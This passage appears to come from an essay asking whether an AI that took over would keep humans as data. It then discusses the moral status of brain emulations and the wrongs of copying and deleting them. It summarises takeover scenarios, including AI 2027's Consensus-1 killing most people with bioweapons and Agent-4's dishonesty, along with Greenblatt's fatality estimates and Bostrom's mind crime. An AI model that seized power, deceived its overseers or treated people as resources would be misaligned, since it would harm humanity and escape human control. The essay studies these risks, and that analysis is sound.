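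However, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when the training data mixes real and synthetic examples. Part of the disagreement may be about words, since *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* notes that researchers use "model collapse" to mean different things.

Developers can also have an AI generate a lot of data and train the next version on the best samples, which John Clark Levin points out is often feasible. This works well where something other than the model can tell good output from bad, such as the result of a chess game or the tests for a computer program. *It's All Training* (2026) even presents a fully synthetic recipe for training language models, although the models that write synthetic text have generally learned to write from people.

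None of this gives an AI much reason to keep people alive, because the real data can be old. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats keeping historical data and adding new real data at each step as separate remedies. An archive is enough for the first. New data helps when the world has changed since the archive was made, but in a world without people, human opinion would no longer change.

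"Real" data also means data from whatever the model is meant to match. An AI that predicts the behaviour of stars needs telescope observations, and interviews with people wouldn't help. Model collapse therefore gives an AI a reason to consult people only if it needs to predict or imitate them.

### Does being hard to predict make people worth studying?

A reader of the essay *AI Needs Us?* objected that the digits of π never run out either, and that the only way to know more of them is to keep computing. By the essay's reasoning, an AI would have to build ever larger computers to find more digits, and it could build them from the atoms in human bodies. The author replied that an AI must value increasingly complex things to become superintelligent, and that humanity is more complex than π.

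The reply assumes that AI would have particular values, and it also needs a different meaning of "complex". If complexity means Kolmogorov complexity, the most complex thing an AI could study is pure noise, such as television static, which nobody finds interesting because there is nothing in it to understand. People are interesting because their behaviour has patterns that are hard to find. But an AI can learn those patterns and then have no further use for their source, and Schmidhuber expects it to lose interest at that point.

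Park and colleagues' best agents matched people's survey answers almost as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later, so most of what remains to be predicted on questions like these is people's inconsistency. But survey answers are easier to predict than choices in games for real money, and inventions, friendships and wars are presumably harder still, so an AI might keep finding new patterns in human behavior for a long time.

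Even if the only way to predict the outcome of a process is to run it, an AI could run it on something other than the original. An emulation of a woman's brain would be as good an example of how people behave as she is. But it would soon diverge from her because small differences grow, as they do in snooker, so an AI would have to watch her to learn what she in particular will do next year.

A second reader of the essay thought that AI would need some real people to calibrate its simulations, but would stop needing them once the calibration succeeded. The author answered that AI could never simulate humanity perfectly without humanity to observe. The reader agreed that real people might be useful for checking the simulations, and suggested that they could live on thousands of real planets under a fake sky, as in *The Truman Show*.

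A third reader made what seems to be the best objection, that nobody designed humanity to be interesting, and a superintelligence could make something better for nearly any purpose, including that one. Patel similarly asked Musk why an AI would find humans more interesting than whatever it could turn them into. Musk answered that many copies of the same robot are less interesting than people. Patel replied that an AI could make a million different kinds of robot, and Musk did not explain why humans would be more interesting than those.

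At a conference in 2009, Yudkowsky gave Schmidhuber the example of an AI whose goal is to find simple explanations for complicated observations. The AI could build devices that each turn a short hidden number, or seed, into a long and confusing stream of output, and then reveal the seed, which explains the whole stream. This would satisfy the goal millions of times a second, even though it sounds pointless to a person, because the goal doesn't require the explanations to matter.

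All these arguments grant that the AI wants knowledge for its own sake. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that it might not, because an AI can decide when to seek information by calculating what the information is worth. Suppose it has to choose between two factory designs, one worth 100 to it and the other 60. If it has no idea which is which, a blind choice gets 80 on average and an informed one gets 100, so finding out is worth 20. If it is already 99% sure, its best guess gets 99.6 on average, so finding out is worth only 0.4.

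An AI that reasoned like this would study people closely while they could still interfere with its plans, and much less after it had taken over. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is the most likely way for a superintelligence to learn, but they acknowledge that training could give an AI something like real curiosity.

### Hens, cattle and horses

Suppose an AI did want something it could get only from people. *If Anyone Builds It* explores this with a deliberately neutral example, an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into more symmetrical things. Similarly, the machines in *The Matrix* use people for power when they could use better sources. Even if the AI had an unusual idea of symmetry that ranked humans very highly, the people alive today wouldn't be the best possible examples. The AI could clone the most symmetrical person,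 or engineer better ones, and store them wherever that took the fewest resources.

Farmers have treated hens in much this way. Nobody has a cheaper way to make eggs, so farmers keep a great many hens, often in terrible conditions because that produces the most eggs for the money. Breeders have also changed the animals. Modern hens lay faster than hens did a thousand years ago, and some chickens grow breasts so large that they can't walk. Cattle farmers decide which of their animals mate. Farmers may not always need the animals, though. Start-ups are trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed there will be far fewer cows.

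What happened to horses after cars arrived is a precedent for how a powerful AI might treat people. If Anyone Builds It's *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* reports that the number of horses fell by more than 80% from a peak around 1910. Some of the remaining horses were still useful, and people kept others because they loved them.

An AI that kept people for data might leave them alone, or at least let them think it had, if it wanted to study natural human behaviour, because people behave differently in captivity. That would protect them from being altered or locked up, but not from famine, war or bereavement, which are part of natural human life. An AI that wanted to understand these would have no reason to prevent them, and might even cause them, because experiments usually reveal more than observation does. If it wanted answers to particular questions rather than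 a record of natural behaviour, it could breed people who answered quickly and never got bored.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient means to anything. Factory farms face pressure to treat chickens better because some people care about chickens as well as cheap eggs. Similarly, an AI would treat people well only if it cared about them at least a little.

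Their conclusion is about efficiency, so it applies most clearly to an AI that pursues its goals as far as it can. An AI with many goals, some of which it could satisfy with few resources, might tolerate a lot of inefficiency, as people do when they keep a dog that is too old to work.

### Records and copies instead of people

Records need much less upkeep than living people. A complete brain scan needs no food and could be stored for a million years until the AI thinks of a question. Making the scan would take technology that nobody has today, but the AI would probably need technology at least as advanced to take over the solar system.

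In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares say they can't rule out that an AI would keep records of people. It might preserve brains "in amber", or store a file that describes how people's atoms used to fit together. They also mention "exotic scenarios" in which it occasionally runs emulations in a controlled setting. In the most plausible story they know of where humanity lives on after an AI takeover, the AI keeps records of the people who once lived, sends out probes to collect the energy of other stars, and meets a distant civilisation that wants to buy a copy of the records. The buyers then run digital humans for their own purposes, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider a happy ending.

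AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, includes several of these outcomes in one of its two endings. In that ending, an AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". According to a footnote, arguably only a few people actually died.

By 2035 Consensus-1 has covered the Earth with laboratories and data centres. It has also made "bioengineered human-like creatures", which are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". They sit in office-like rooms, look at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approve of everything. Consensus-1 keeps them because it partly inherited the goals of an earlier model, Agent-4, and their approval satisfies some of that model's drives. The creatures fit the farm analogy well, since the AI has redesigned people to supply one thing, though that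 thing is approval rather than data.

The scenario also gives Agent-4 curiosity and a drive to gain knowledge, but almost no concern for what humans want. Apart from its dishonesty, Agent-4 is roughly the AI that Musk hopes for. It keeps the data, and its successor kills the people. A story can't show that this outcome is likely, but it does show how an AI could find humanity worth studying and still not keep it alive.

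### Would an AI care about people, or trade for them?

The more serious argument that people might survive an AI takeover is that the AI would lose very little by sparing them, whatever their value as data. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that sparing people would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads, or emulations, might take about a trillionth. An AI that cared about people very slightly might therefore spare them. If it didn't care at all, others, such as aliens it expects to meet, might give it something in return for keeping people alive.

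Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive of this kind. But he sees about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI might be impatient, might be racing against other AIs, or might never get round to such a minor priority. Together, these estimates give about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive exists and is enough. After adding other dangers, including the takeover itself, he guesses that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

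One reader accepted the outline of this argument but gave at most a 15% chance that an AI would care even slightly. The reader argued that an AI trained well enough to care about people properly wouldn't have taken over. If a few human-related goals did survive, the reader thought they would probably be distorted. For example, the AI might run crude simulations of people who tell it "amazing work" all day, much like the creatures in AI 2027.

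Despite these different numbers, the two sides agree about what an indifferent AI would do. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to people would destroy all life that began on Earth. Greenblatt also expects everyone to die if an AI with nearly all the power has no motive to keep people alive. Both therefore reject Schmidhuber's comparison with ants. They disagree mainly about how likely training or the prospect of trade is to give an AI such a motive.

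Whether an AI kept living people or copies would also depend on its motive. If it only wanted to avoid wiping people out, it could keep them as uploads, using perhaps a thousandth of the resources that living bodies need. Greenblatt counts uploading people as death if they would object on reflection, so he would count people copied into a Matrix against their will as dead.

Even a mild interest in data might be enough for a powerful AI to keep people, since keeping them would take few of its resources, if it cared about human behaviour in particular and its records and emulations couldn't satisfy that interest. But it wouldn't need everyone. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate, to within about one percentage point, the share of all people who would answer yes to a question, and data from the other eight billion would add very little.

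## Would a recorded or emulated mind have moral status?

If an AI kept 10,000 living people for data, each of them would have moral status, meaning that their interests would count for their own sake. Scans of their brains stored on a disk might have none. Developers already make, or hope to make, several things that fall between a living person and a stored scan. Philosophers disagree about the moral status of most of these, largely because they disagree about what makes anything conscious.

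### What moral status depends on

In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a being has at least some moral status if it is capable of consciousness, and none if it isn't and never will be. By consciousness he means experience of any kind, such as seeing a colour. He asks readers to imagine a runaway trolley that will kill one conscious human unless the driver steers it into five "zombies", beings almost identical to people but without any experience. Most of the people he has polled would steer into the zombies. When the choice is between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies, opinions are less clear, and Chalmers wavers.

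The philosopher Peter Singer sets a narrower test, under which only beings that can suffer or enjoy things have moral status. Chalmers objects that someone could see, think and pursue goals without ever feeling pleasure or pain, and that killing such a person to save an hour on the way to work would be monstrous. The dispute matters for emulations because some researchers suggest leaving out the parts of a brain that produce pain. An emulation with no good or bad feelings would have no moral status on Singer's view, but on Chalmers's view it could have about as much as anyone else.

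80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, describes another view, on which anything with goals or desires can be harmed by having them frustrated, even if it feels nothing. On this view, an AI agent might have some moral status whichever theory of consciousness is true. People who hold this view have to explain why a thermostat's "goal" of 20 degrees doesn't count.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, propose two principles that would apply to emulations. If two beings have the same conscious experience and can do the same things, they have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They compare ignoring this to racism, and point out that even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would matter as much as any other. The principles apply only to beings that have the same experience, so someone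 who believes that silicon can't feel anything can accept both and still think that an emulation has no moral status.

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza similarly argue that an AI can deserve less consideration than a person only if there is a relevant difference between them. They count only psychological and social differences as directly relevant.

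### What makes something conscious?

Functionalists believe that consciousness depends on how a process is organised, and that the material doesn't matter as long as it can support that organisation. The best-known argument for this is a thought experiment about replacing a brain piece by piece. Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a version in 1980, and Chalmers developed it in the 1990s.

Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron in a woman's brain with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron would have. The rest of her brain receives the same signals as before, so she behaves as before. The surgeon carries on until her whole brain is made of chips. When she looks at a tomato, she still says she sees bright red.

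If she no longer experiences anything, her experience must have either vanished when the surgeon replaced some particular neuron or faded gradually. It seems arbitrary that replacing one neuron out of 86 billion would end her experience. If her experience faded, there was a time when she saw a washed-out pink and sincerely believed she was seeing bright red, although nothing was wrong with her reasoning. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes her experience would survive.

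The philosopher John Searle thought that experience could fade in such a case while the patient's voice kept saying that all was well. What the woman says can't settle whether her experience has faded, because the chips ensure that she will say the same things either way.

The argument also does not cover an emulation. Each chip in her head physically acts on its neighbours, whereas an ordinary computer's processors each calculate the behaviour of many neurons in turn. Chalmers believes that the pattern of cause and effect among the program's states is enough for consciousness, and concludes in *Reality+* that a perfect simulation of a human brain would have the same sort of consciousness as the original. In an earlier paper, *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, he acknowledges that the underlying idea, that the right computation is sufficient for a mind, is controversial.

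Searle denied that running a program is enough to produce consciousness. He pointed out that nobody can digest a pizza by running a simulation of digestion, and he thought that brains produce consciousness through physical powers that a program lacks. Functionalists can reply that some simulations are the real thing, since a simulated calculator really does add. They and Searle disagree about whether feeling pain is more like adding or digesting.

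Searle never identified the powers that matter. The neuroscientist Anil Seth is more specific in "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism" (2025). He argues that we can't separate what a brain does from what it is made of as cleanly as we can separate a program from a computer. He suggests that experience may arise from a living body's constant work to keep itself alive, such as regulating its temperature and blood chemistry. An emulation wouldn't have a metabolism, even if it modeled one. Seth thinks this makes conscious computers unlikely, though not impossible.

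*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) summarises Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness may depend on how neurons convert signals between electrical and chemical form. In that case, a conscious emulation would need far more detail than supporters of emulation usually plan for, and might not be possible at all.

Integrated information theory, founded by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives the clearest answer about emulations. It measures how far the parts of a physical system, taken together, constrain one another's past and future states beyond what the parts do separately. In the theory, this amount, called Φ (phi), is the amount of consciousness. A computer's parts are its physical components, such as transistors, and the program it runs makes almost no difference to Φ. Each transistor in an ordinary computer acts directly on only a few others, so the machine as a whole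 has hardly any Φ. According to the theory, an ordinary computer running a perfect emulation of someone with toothache would therefore produce reports of pain without anyone feeling it, but a computer whose physical circuits influenced one another as neurons do could be conscious.

This theory has consequences that many people find hard to believe. It implies that a brain could be conscious even if all its neurons were silent, as long as they could still affect one another. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that, under the theory, a large enough grid of simple logic gates could be more conscious than a person, and Tononi accepted that conclusion.

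None of these views is generally accepted. In a 2020 survey of more than 1,000 philosophers, cited by 80,000 Hours, nearly 40% were inclined to think that some future AI systems would be conscious, and about 27% were inclined to think they wouldn't. A functionalist answer about emulations is therefore worth taking seriously, but it is too disputed to rely on.

### From a file to a faithful copy

The answers in this table assume an ordinary computer.

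| Case | Conscious, according to functionalists? | Conscious, according to biological views? | Conscious, according to integrated information theory? | Does it have goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored brain recording | No | No | No | No |
| Stored brain map, not running | No | No | No | No |
| Network fine-tuned on brain data | No more than before the tuning | No | Hardly at all | Only if it already did |
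| Language model imitating a person | Disputed | No | Hardly at all | Perhaps, if it acts as an agent |
| Coarse emulation | Depends on what it leaves out | Probably not | Hardly at all | Perhaps |
| Faithful emulation | Yes | Probably not | Hardly at all | Yes |

A person under a general anaesthetic feels nothing, yet she keeps her moral status because she will wake up. A stored brain map also feels nothing, but it could become conscious only if somebody ran it, so its moral status might depend on whether anyone is able and willing to run it. If a woman had her brain preserved in the hope of revival, deleting the only scan could wrong her, whether or not the scan itself has moral status.

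Fine-tuning a model on brain data changes it much less than the name suggests. Moussa and colleagues' speech models learned only to match blurred fMRI scans, which did not copy a listener's memories or the circuits that produce pain. If such a model has moral status, it probably had it before the fine-tuning.

A language model trained on someone's diary might describe a burn more movingly than the diarist could, but this would be weak evidence that the model feels pain, because it learned to imitate people's descriptions of pain. The same applies to agents built from interviews. The model might still be conscious for some other reason. Kimpton-Nye (2025), in *Algorithmic AI Consciousness*, argues that being an algorithm doesn't prevent a system from being conscious. But if the model were conscious, it would have a language model's experiences, and we would have no particular reason to expect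 them to resemble the diarist's.

An emulation's words are better evidence. If its makers copied only neurons and connections, and it cried out when it touched a virtual stove, the cry would come from a copy of whatever makes people cry out. The evidence is weaker if the makers also adjusted the emulation until it behaved like the original.

If an emulation is coarse, functionalists have to ask whether it leaves out the parts that feelings depend on. Eon's fly model largely leaves out hunger, so it is hard to see how it could suffer from hunger. Size doesn't settle the question, since the Fudan model was the size of a human brain but had no behaviour.

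Laboratories have also produced something like the reverse of an emulation. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, an Australian company, reported that dishes of about 800,000 living neurons, some human and some from mice, had learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong. Electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells, whose activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable electrical pulse after a hit and a burst of random stimulation after a miss, and the rallies grew longer. The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience", by which the researchers meant that the cells adapted to what they sensed. Other neuroscientists objected to the word. The dish has the material that Searle thought necessary, but it has no body to keep alive and only about one neuron for every 100,000 in a human brain. Under integrated information theory, the dish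 may well be more conscious than a perfect emulation of a human on an ordinary computer, whereas a functionalist would consider the emulation more conscious.

### Would replaying a recording recreate the experience?

A recording does nothing while it sits on a disk, but somebody could play it back. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, imagine recording every spike in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button. They then take the experiment through three steps:

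1. Electrodes force each neuron to fire exactly as it did before, overriding any signals from other neurons. She presses the button again.
2. The researchers block every synapse, so that the neurons can't affect one another, and repeat the playback. The firing stays the same.
3. They cut out the part of her brain that handles vision, and play the recording into both pieces.

If firing alone causes experience, she should see green every time. The researchers could then keep cutting until her neurons lay far apart, and together the neurons would still see a green light. Anyone who finds this absurd has to say where the experience stopped and why. According to integrated information theory, it stops at the first step, because the neurons no longer influence one another. Under theories that link consciousness to the brain's electromagnetic field, it could last until the surgery. Gidon and colleagues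 find that several leading theories, including some functionalist ones, give no clear reason for it to stop.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin had used a kind of playback against functionalism decades earlier. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, asks how little a machine could do while running a conscious program. Suppose some program feels a toothache when it runs on certain data. Maudlin imagines a clockwork computer called Klara that runs this program and stores its data in water troughs, where a full trough means 1 and an empty one means 0. He then designs a lazier machine, Olympia:

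1. He lines up the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them.
2. An arm moves along the row, filling or emptying each trough just as Klara would. It pays no attention to what the troughs contain.
3. He puts a float in each trough and chains it to a stationary copy of Klara, jammed at that step of the program. If a trough ever held the wrong amount of water, its float would move and release the copy, which would finish the program correctly.

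When Olympia runs on the original data, the floats and the copies of Klara stay still, and the arm carries out every step. Without the copies, the arm would only be repeating a fixed routine, which is too trivial to count as running the program. With the copies attached, Olympia would respond correctly to any data, and so counts as running the program. Functionalists would have to say that Olympia has a toothache while the chains are attached and loses it if somebody unhooks them, even though the same physical activity happens in both cases. Maudlin assumes that experience depends only on the physical activity at the time, and concludes that no computational theory of consciousness can work.

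A follow-up to the green-light experiment, *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), describes a similar conflict in a computer model of five neurons. A device compares each neuron with a recording and injects current only if the neuron departs from it. When the model is given the same green-light input again, the neurons match the recording and the device does nothing. If the light had been red, the device would have forced the neurons to respond as if it were green. The device therefore prevents any other response without changing what actually happens.

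Functionalists have answered Maudlin in different ways. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, proposes that a computation depends only on changes in the materials that carry it out, so Olympia's idle machinery isn't part of it. *Conscious Computations* suggests that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with the actual computations. Functionalists could also reject Maudlin's assumption and accept that what a system *would* do affects what it feels now. That seems strange, but if a system doesn't have to respond to its input to count as computing, a rock or a pail of water might be running a mind, as *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience* points out.

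The question may be easier to answer for AI training than in general. Suppose an operator saves the state of every neuron while an emulation spends an hour answering questions, then trains a thousand models on the file. The training program reads the numbers and adjusts a different network. No simulated neurons fire, and nothing computes the emulation's next thought, so none of the main theories gives much reason to think anyone lives through the hour again.

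Restarting the emulation from a saved state is different from replaying a recording, at least for functionalists. The program computes each step again and would respond differently if the question changed, so a hundred runs may well produce a hundred experiences. If the hour is unpleasant, it would be better to record it once and reuse the file.

### When does a prediction become an emulation?

A network trained on brain recordings starts out as a simulation, and accuracy alone doesn't make it an emulation. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, illustrate this with weather models. One model might predict tomorrow's temperature from statistics about previous days, while another calculates how the air moves. Both could be accurate, but only the second goes through anything like the steps that produce the weather.

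The same can happen with three neurons. Suppose A makes B fire and B makes C fire, so that C fires shortly after A in every recording. A network can learn to predict C from A and ignore B. Its predictions are perfect until a researcher silences B. The animal's C then stays quiet, but the network still predicts that it will fire. A single experiment like this reveals a mistake that more recordings of the same kind wouldn't.

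Now suppose a better network receives the state of every neuron and correctly predicts their states a millisecond later, from any starting state, including states that researchers have forced on the brain. Somebody runs it by feeding each prediction back in as the next input. The network then passes through the brain's states in order, and each state depends on the previous one as it does in the brain. It seems fair to call this network an emulation at the level of neurons, however it calculates each step. A network that jumped straight from the first state to the state an hour later would not be one, even if its predictions were always right.

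Recordings alone are unlikely to get a network that far. Even if each of the worm's 302 neurons could only be on or off, there would be

2³⁰² ≈ 8 × 10⁹⁰

possible states, and no set of recordings could include more than a tiny fraction of them. Training can work anyway because each neuron responds directly to a limited number of others. But a modeller who takes advantage of this by building in the wiring has already supplied part of the emulation by hand.

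Nobody knows whether simulating individual neurons is detailed enough to emulate a mind. Linssen and Koene note that the 2008 roadmap considered eleven levels of detail, from one equation for a whole population of neurons down to individual molecules. They find the cell level plausible but warn that small errors could matter. Missing connections in the brain map could erase memories. Time steps that are too long can make the simulated neurons fire in unison when real ones wouldn't, but halving the step typically doubles the computing required.

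Linssen and Koene suggest comparing an emulation with the original person on a large set of tests of brain activity and of skills such as memory and language. For example, the emulation of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic. They say that passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful copy.

An emulation that fails tests of fidelity could still have feelings. A person with severe amnesia would fail most memory tests but can still be in pain. Fidelity measures how closely an emulation matches the original person, so even a poor copy could have moral status of its own.

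### Acting before anyone knows

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a rule for this situation. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes him as saying that researchers should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would get the protection that a laboratory mouse gets. Sandberg suggests giving it virtual painkillers, according to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*

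In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, Bostrom (2018) defends this kind of caution with a story about two pest exterminators who have sealed a building. One hears what might be knocking from inside. The other asks if it could have been the wind and, told that it could, decides to start fumigating. Since they are unsure whether anyone is inside, they should check first.

Sandberg's rule is easy to apply because it doesn't require settling which theory of consciousness is true. But it covers only copies, so it doesn't apply to a language model that imitates a person. It also sets no standard for how good a copy has to be. Taken literally, it would give Eon's fly model the status of a fly, although the model lacks much of what might make a fly's life go well or badly.

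Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposes a more flexible approach in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He asks whether there is a realistic possibility, given the evidence, that something is sentient, meaning that it can have good or bad experiences. If so, society should take precautions in proportion to the risk. Panels of ordinary citizens would hear from experts and then decide what is proportionate. For AI, he thinks regulation should stay ahead of the technology, because sentient systems could arrive before anyone recognises them. A faithful human emulation would easily meet Birch's test, since many philosophers hold theories on which it would be conscious. The approach also covers systems that aren't copies, but it depends on panels making good judgements about questions on which experts disagree.

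Neither proposal seems likely to halt useful research on today's emulations, despite the objection that both would do so because of suffering that may not exist. British law on animal experiments protects vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, but not worms or flies, so treating an emulated worm or fly like the animal would add no legal restrictions in Britain. An emulated mouse would require more paperwork, but research on living mice continues under those rules. Bostrom suggests adapting the principles for animal research, which tell scientists to replace animals where they can, use fewer of them and reduce their suffering. MacSurfer reports that Sandberg doesn't want emulation experiments to stop, and thinks researchers could leave out the signals that correspond to pain.

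Emulated animals could also replace living ones. Whether this reduces suffering depends on how many times researchers run them. Suppose a painful experiment needs either 50 live mice or 100,000 runs of an emulated one, and there is a 1% chance that the emulation suffers as a mouse does. The expected number of suffering mice is then 1,000 (100,000 × 0.01), 20 times as many as in the experiment with live mice. Regulators would therefore need to limit the number of runs as well as what happens in each one.

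The objection is stronger for human emulations. Under Sandberg's rule, a developer would need an emulation's consent, as with a living volunteer, which would rule out many of the uses that make emulations attractive as training data. At the estimated cost of $40,000 an hour, few of those uses would make commercial sense anyway. Research into how people's values change over time would be a greater loss, although some emulations might agree to take part.

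Early failures could be harder to deal with. Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that flawed scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that researchers have a duty to look after. If it would be wrong to let a living patient in the same condition die, then under his rule it would also be wrong to switch off the emulation for good. BioEdge quotes his worry that laboratories could end up with many "patients" who use a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. Pausing them and storing their files might help, but it isn't clear how long it would be acceptable to leave a person paused.

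The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would avoid such cases by banning research that aims to create artificial consciousness. A ban would also prevent emulations that had good lives, and research that could reduce suffering elsewhere. Birch's approach allows less drastic measures, such as letting researchers start with simple animals and requiring a new review before they emulate a mouse or a human.

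Treating something as conscious when it isn't could do harm too. *Does neural computation feel like something?* considers this the greater risk with machines, because people might put a machine's apparent welfare ahead of a human's. 80,000 Hours adds that people might choose to replace themselves with digital copies that feel nothing.

The confidence we need before taking a precaution should therefore depend on how much we would lose if the emulation turned out to feel nothing. A modest chance that it suffers is enough to justify giving it virtual painkillers, but we would need to be almost certain that it can feel before letting a living person die to save it.

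## What wrongs could be done to an emulated mind used for training?

If an emulation has moral status, much of what would make it useful for training could also harm it. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates this with a fictional emulation called Emma. In 2080 a company called OpenMind builds her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The first versions are as confused as people in dreams or psychosis, and the company improves them by trial and error. Once Emma can think clearly, the company puts her in invented situations to see what she would do, and sometimes lets her believe that she has escaped. When she makes a bad choice, it erases her memory, changes her settings and tests her again. It also finds that she does office work best when she thinks she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday.

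Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs in this treatment. OpenMind creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys copies of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her, exploits her, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. Bradley and Saad are writing about attempts to make AI safe, so a developer who only wanted training data could skip some of this treatment, such as testing Emma's loyalty with a fake bereavement, but would still copy, reset and delete her.

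### Copying a mind and repeating an hour

Copying an emulated woman harms her privacy, even if it doesn't hurt and she never finds out, because it gives somebody else everything she knows, from her passwords to her real opinion of her sister. The copy has interests too. It remembers a home and a marriage, and may wake up to learn that it has neither. It is hard to identify anyone who has lost something if the woman agreed to the copying and regards anyone with her memories and character as herself, and if the copies live well.

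Running the copies is where the numbers become large. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 copies and puts each through 10,000 episodes of an hour, restoring the saved state after every one:

1,000 × 10,000 × 1 hour = 10 million hours ≈ 1,140 years

Ten million hours of brain time is about 14 lifetimes of 80 years, without any sleep. At the estimated $40,000 per hour, it would cost $400 billion, which no developer would pay for one person's answers. If the price fell a thousandfold, it would cost $400 million.

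No copy would ever feel that the work had lasted more than an hour. This would reduce boredom, since the tenth hour of a dull job is worse than the first and no copy would get past the first. But a toothache would hurt just as much without any memory of yesterday's. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) holds that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. A developer learns nothing from repeating an identical run, so the useful runs would differ from one another. These would count as separate experiences even on the view that exactly identical runs amount to one experience and repeating them adds no suffering.

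### Is deleting an hour-old copy a death?

An operator might have a copy answer questions for an hour, then delete it and keep the saved state from which it started. If you survive as long as someone carries on with your memories and character, the copy has lost one hour, like a person who can't remember the end of a party. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to think about short-lived copies in roughly this way, and to ask themselves whether they want to remember a piece of work rather than whether they want to die.

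The other view is that the copy became a separate person when it started running. Deleting her takes away the future she had planned, and starting a very similar person from the same file doesn't make up for that loss. Bradley and Saad lean towards this view, since they treat deleting whole copies as destroying persons, though they allow that a person may survive having her memory erased.

The distinction between forgetting and death is hard to apply to an emulated mind. An operator can load a state saved an hour earlier over the running copy, which sounds like erasing an hour of memory. The operator can also delete the copy and start a new one from the same file, which sounds like killing someone and replacing her. Both leave the computer in the same state, so anyone who thinks the first is forgetting and the second is death has to find some other difference between them.

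The two views differ less as a copy gets older. After ten years it would have friends and projects that are missing from the saved file, and deleting it would be a serious loss even if it counted only as amnesia. A copy that expects to end at five o'clock may also be terrified, whichever theory of survival is right, and the operator could prevent this only by persuading it otherwise or deceiving it.

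Bradley and Saad raise two objections to solving the problem by saving a backup of every copy before deleting it. They say it is unclear how often to make backups, and that somebody would have to make sure nobody ever destroyed them.

### Editing, speeding up and pausing

When Emma starts to believe that humans shouldn't dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief. This harms her interest in forming her views for her own reasons. It may also harm her health. Carl Shulman, quoted in Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*, expected that experiments in altering emulations would leave most of them impaired or mentally ill but make a few of them more productive. Those few successes would give companies a reason to keep trying.

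Someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter could approve of an edit that made an emulation enjoy its work. Editing an emulation at its own request, for instance to remove a phobia, looks like ordinary medicine. But editing it for compliance partly defeats the purpose of using it for training, because a developer who wants to know what a person would think of an answer learns little from a copy edited to agree with him.

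Running an emulation faster or slower than normal seems harmless in itself, since according to Bostrom and Shulman the same computation produces the same experience whether it takes an hour or half an hour. But it can harm the emulation's relationships with people outside. If an emulated woman ran at five times normal speed and her brother took a day to reply to a message, she would experience a five-day wait. At the Fudan simulation's speed, 1/120 of normal, more than two years would pass for him during one of her weeks. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has therefore raised the idea of "time-rate rights", meaning a right to run at the speed of the society one wants to live in. An emulation whose friends all ran at the same speed would have much less need for this right.

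A paused emulation feels nothing and doesn't notice the gap, but it can still lose a great deal. Its parents, for example, may have died by the time it wakes. If it agreed to the pause and knows when the pause will end, the experience is much like a long voyage. A pause that never ends has the same effect on the emulation as deletion, and BioEdge asks whether stored emulations could demand to run from time to time.

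### Mind crime

Bostrom introduced the term "mind crime" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His main example is close to the use of minds as training data. A superintelligent AI creates trillions of conscious simulations of people to understand human psychology, exposes them to various situations, studies their reactions, and destroys them when it has nothing more to learn. Unlike most of the harms that people fear from AI, these would happen inside a computer, where the AI's owners might never notice them.

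Later writers, including Yudkowsky, have emphasised that an AI could do this by accident. Suppose an AI is predicting whether a man will accept a job in another city. It could rely on statistics about people like him, or it could work through his thoughts step by step, including his worry about his father and his dislike of his present boss. If it does the latter in enough detail, the model may itself be a person who worries. It needn't be an accurate copy of the man, because a person with slightly different worries is still a person. The AI might also try out many versions of him, since it doesn't know exactly what he is like. If it modelled a thousand versions of everyone alive, it could create eight trillion people.

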